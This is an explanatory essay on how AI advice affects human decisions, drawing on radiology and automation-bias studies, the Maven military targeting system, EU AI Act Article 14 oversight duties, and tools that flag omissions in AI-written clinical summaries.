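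With *a* at 0.8 and *f* at 0.5, advice raises accuracy by 10 percentage points in cases where the person would be right 60% of the time alone, and lowers it by 5 points where they would be right 90% of the time. If the two kinds of case are equally common, showing advice every time raises average accuracy by 2.5 points, and showing it only in the harder cases raises it by 5. People who could reliably tell good advice from bad would have less need for advice to be limited to the harder cases.

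In a large experiment, Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested an algorithm that gave advice only when it was likely to help. People made significantly better decisions with it than with fixed forms of advice. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) describes a method that fits advice to one person's past decisions and to how often that person will tolerate being contradicted. The method in *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) also accounts for the effort of considering advice, and withholds even the best available advice if that effort would outweigh the benefit.

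All of these methods have to estimate how well the person would do alone. For an air-defence officer, software could base this estimate on her decisions about thousands of airliners but hardly any attackers, so its estimate would be least reliable in the cases where she might most need help.

If no advice appears beside Track 23, the operator might conclude that the software has cleared the aircraft, when the designers meant only that she would judge it better without help. In the experiment in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), people make a financial choice, see either a recommendation or the words "No advice available", and then choose again. The instructions explain that the software gives only recommendations that are likely to be valuable. An explanation like this prevents people from mistaking missing advice for approval, but it could make them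 more willing to accept wrong recommendations.

### Radiologists, AI predictions and patient histories

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues separately varied whether radiologists reading chest X-rays saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses. The predictions didn't help on average, because confident predictions improved accuracy and uncertain ones reduced it.

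The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own reading, and they wrongly treated those predictions as independent evidence, although both came from the same image. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow that triples the odds of disease, and the AI's output, taken alone, quadruples them. Starting from a 10% chance of disease, she would reach 57% if she multiplied the two. But if the AI was responding to the same shadow and had simply measured it better, the right answer is about 31%.

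Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital should usually assign each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes. The AI would then decide its cases without the clinical history, so this works only where the X-ray alone is enough.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found much heavier reliance on AI in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The form of the advice may help explain why these radiologists overused the AI and the other group underused it, since a radiologist has to interpret a probability but can adopt a suggested rating as it stands.

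### Measuring what each side could add

The X-ray example shows why an AI's accuracy is a poor measure of its value to an expert. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the marginal value of AI information as how much it can improve a decision, given what the person already knows. If an AI becomes more accurate by getting better at things the expert already sees, its marginal value may hardly change.

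Doctors' impressions can also add information that a model's score lacks. Suppose a model gives 100 patients the same 30% risk of an infection, and 30 of them have it. Using the score alone, doctors would have to treat all the patients alike, and the best choice would be to treat nobody, which is right for 70. Now suppose doctors had noted that 40 of the patients looked unwell, and 24 of those 40 had the infection. Treating only those 40 is right for 24 of them and for 54 of the other 60, or 78 in total, which is eight more than with the score alone.

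*Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) uses this kind of calculation to find information that people have but don't use, and information that their decisions reflect but the recorded data lack. The calculation doesn't require anyone to say what the extra information is. If officers' decisions predicted hostile aircraft better than the computer's data allowed, a navy would know that the officers were using something else, such as notes on a whiteboard, and could look for it.

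*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) offers two measures of how much an AI's information could improve a person's decisions, one for a whole set of cases and one for a single case. It reports that people improved more with an AI that had more information to add to theirs. The measures assume an ideal decision maker, so they give upper limits on the gain. They also need many past cases with known outcomes, so they can't be used for most of the decisions an air-defence crew worries about.

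### The Maven Smart System

Military organisations have adopted such software with little public evidence of this kind. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US military, grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project to find objects in drone video. NATO's military headquarters announced in April 2025 that the alliance had bought a version, and listed intelligence fusion, targeting and planning among its uses.

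Maven combines data from many sources into one picture and highlights objects that its image-recognition models detect. An analyst can still examine the rest of an image, but an analyst with thousands of images may look only at the highlighted areas and overlook a vehicle that the models failed to detect.

The Maven Smart System has spread quickly. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) gives a Pentagon official's count of its users, and *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that every Marine Corps command gained access in October. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026), the Pentagon's AI chief says that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. A single system is easier to search, but people who use several may notice when two disagree.

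Newer tools go beyond selecting information. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, describes software agents that would propose targets, and reports concern about how much power they would have and who would govern them. Such tools can also produce options faster than a commander can check them. If software offers ten options in ten seconds and a careful check of each takes ten minutes, checking them all takes 100 minutes, and the commander may be tempted to check only the first.

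People also dispute whether AI helps militaries distinguish civilians from military targets. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, analysed early uses of AI targeting in Somalia. It reports that civilian harm increased after AI arrived and finds no evidence that AI reduced it. The increase doesn't show that the software caused the harm, because the US government also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017. But claims that the software protects civilians also need evidence, and the number of users doesn't provide it. Useful evidence would include how often the models mistake a civilian object for a military one, and how often analysts catch the mistake.

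### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act does not cover systems for purely military use, but it will regulate many civilian ones. Article 14 says that people must be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use. In the European Commission's current text, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to

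- understand its capacities and limits and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- intervene or stop it.

For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

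These duties do not apply yet. Amendments now in force moved the date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. It also says that most of the technical standards that would specify how to comply are still in development.

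Article 14 calls for awareness of automation bias, but awareness may do little to help people notice what a system leaves out. When Skitka and her colleagues explained automation bias errors to students, the students followed wrong advice less often but missed just as many events that the aid failed to announce. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The family doctor can override the summary of her patient's stay, but nothing in the summary gives her a reason to. Article 14 doesn't expressly require a system to show what it left out, though a regulator could argue that people can't understand a summariser's limits without that information.

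### Source links, lists of omissions and stated uncertainty

Links to sources are the most common remedy. A doctor who clicks on "usual medicines" would see Monday's entry with the word warfarin, which might make her think of the INR. Links also make it easier to catch invented statements. But they run from the summary to the record, so an entry the summary leaves out has no link. Links in the other direction would help more. The record could, for example, mark every entry the summary didn't use.

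A hospital could also ask a second language model whether anything is missing. Fox and colleagues tested this with 500 pairs of notes that were identical except for an error in one of them. Eight versions of such a checker gave the flawed note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when the error was added or altered text, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission, where chance is 50%. This is probably because an omission leaves the checker no text to examine.

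The checkers did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete ones. If 25 notes in 100 had an omission, this checker would flag about six of them and two complete notes. Doctors should therefore take a flag seriously, because most flags would be right. But an unflagged note should reassure them very little, because about 21% of unflagged notes would still have an omission, compared with 25% of all notes before the check.

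Another approach is to show the doctor a list of probable omissions. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) scores each sentence of the record for its importance and for how likely the summary is to have missed it, and flags sentences that pass a threshold on both. It sets the thresholds using labelled documents so that, with 95% confidence, the average share of omissions left unflagged is at most 15%.

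Three clinicians did 75 reviews, 37 with the flags and 38 without. The share of omissions that a clinician highlighted or the software flagged rose from 50.4% without the flags to 79.0% with them, and reviews took no longer. However, the 79.0% includes omissions that the software flagged but the clinician ignored. The share that clinicians highlighted themselves rose only to 60.3%, which was not a statistically significant increase, and an automated check found that the edited summaries improved by similar amounts with and without the flags.

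The lists can also grow long. For one set of discharge records that averaged 359 sentences, the software had to flag 236 to meet its target, so a doctor who checked them all would read about two-thirds of the record. The tool that Lin and colleagues built ranks its candidates, so a hospital can cut the list to ten. It takes under 20 seconds and costs between 3 and 13 cents per summary. But it bases its ranking on past summaries, so if doctors seldom repeated what pharmacists wrote in those summaries, the tool might leave the INR of 4.6 out of the ten.

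For known dangers, a fixed rule may be safer. The software could copy certain items word for word above every summary, such as allergies, blood-thinning drugs, abnormal results and tests still to be done. This would take a few lines, and doctors would know what to expect there. The rule would have included the INR, but it would miss any danger that nobody had thought to list.

Stating a model's uncertainty helps only if it covers the errors that matter to the operator, including omissions. A model could assign 99% confidence to every sentence in the patient's summary and still leave out the pharmacist's entry. A confidence score beside each sentence might make the summary look more complete than it is. The chest X-ray experiment also suggests that people don't always use an uncertain prediction well, even when they can see the probability.

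Stating what the summary covers would be more useful. Software can report with certainty which notes it sent to the model, and doctors who used the Epic tool would have benefited from knowing when it had received only two. Determining which notes the summary reflects is harder and requires another imperfect check. The software could keep the result short by grouping the notes by author, for example "not reflected: one pharmacist's note, three nursing notes". A family doctor who knew that her patient took warfarin would have good reason to open the pharmacist's note.
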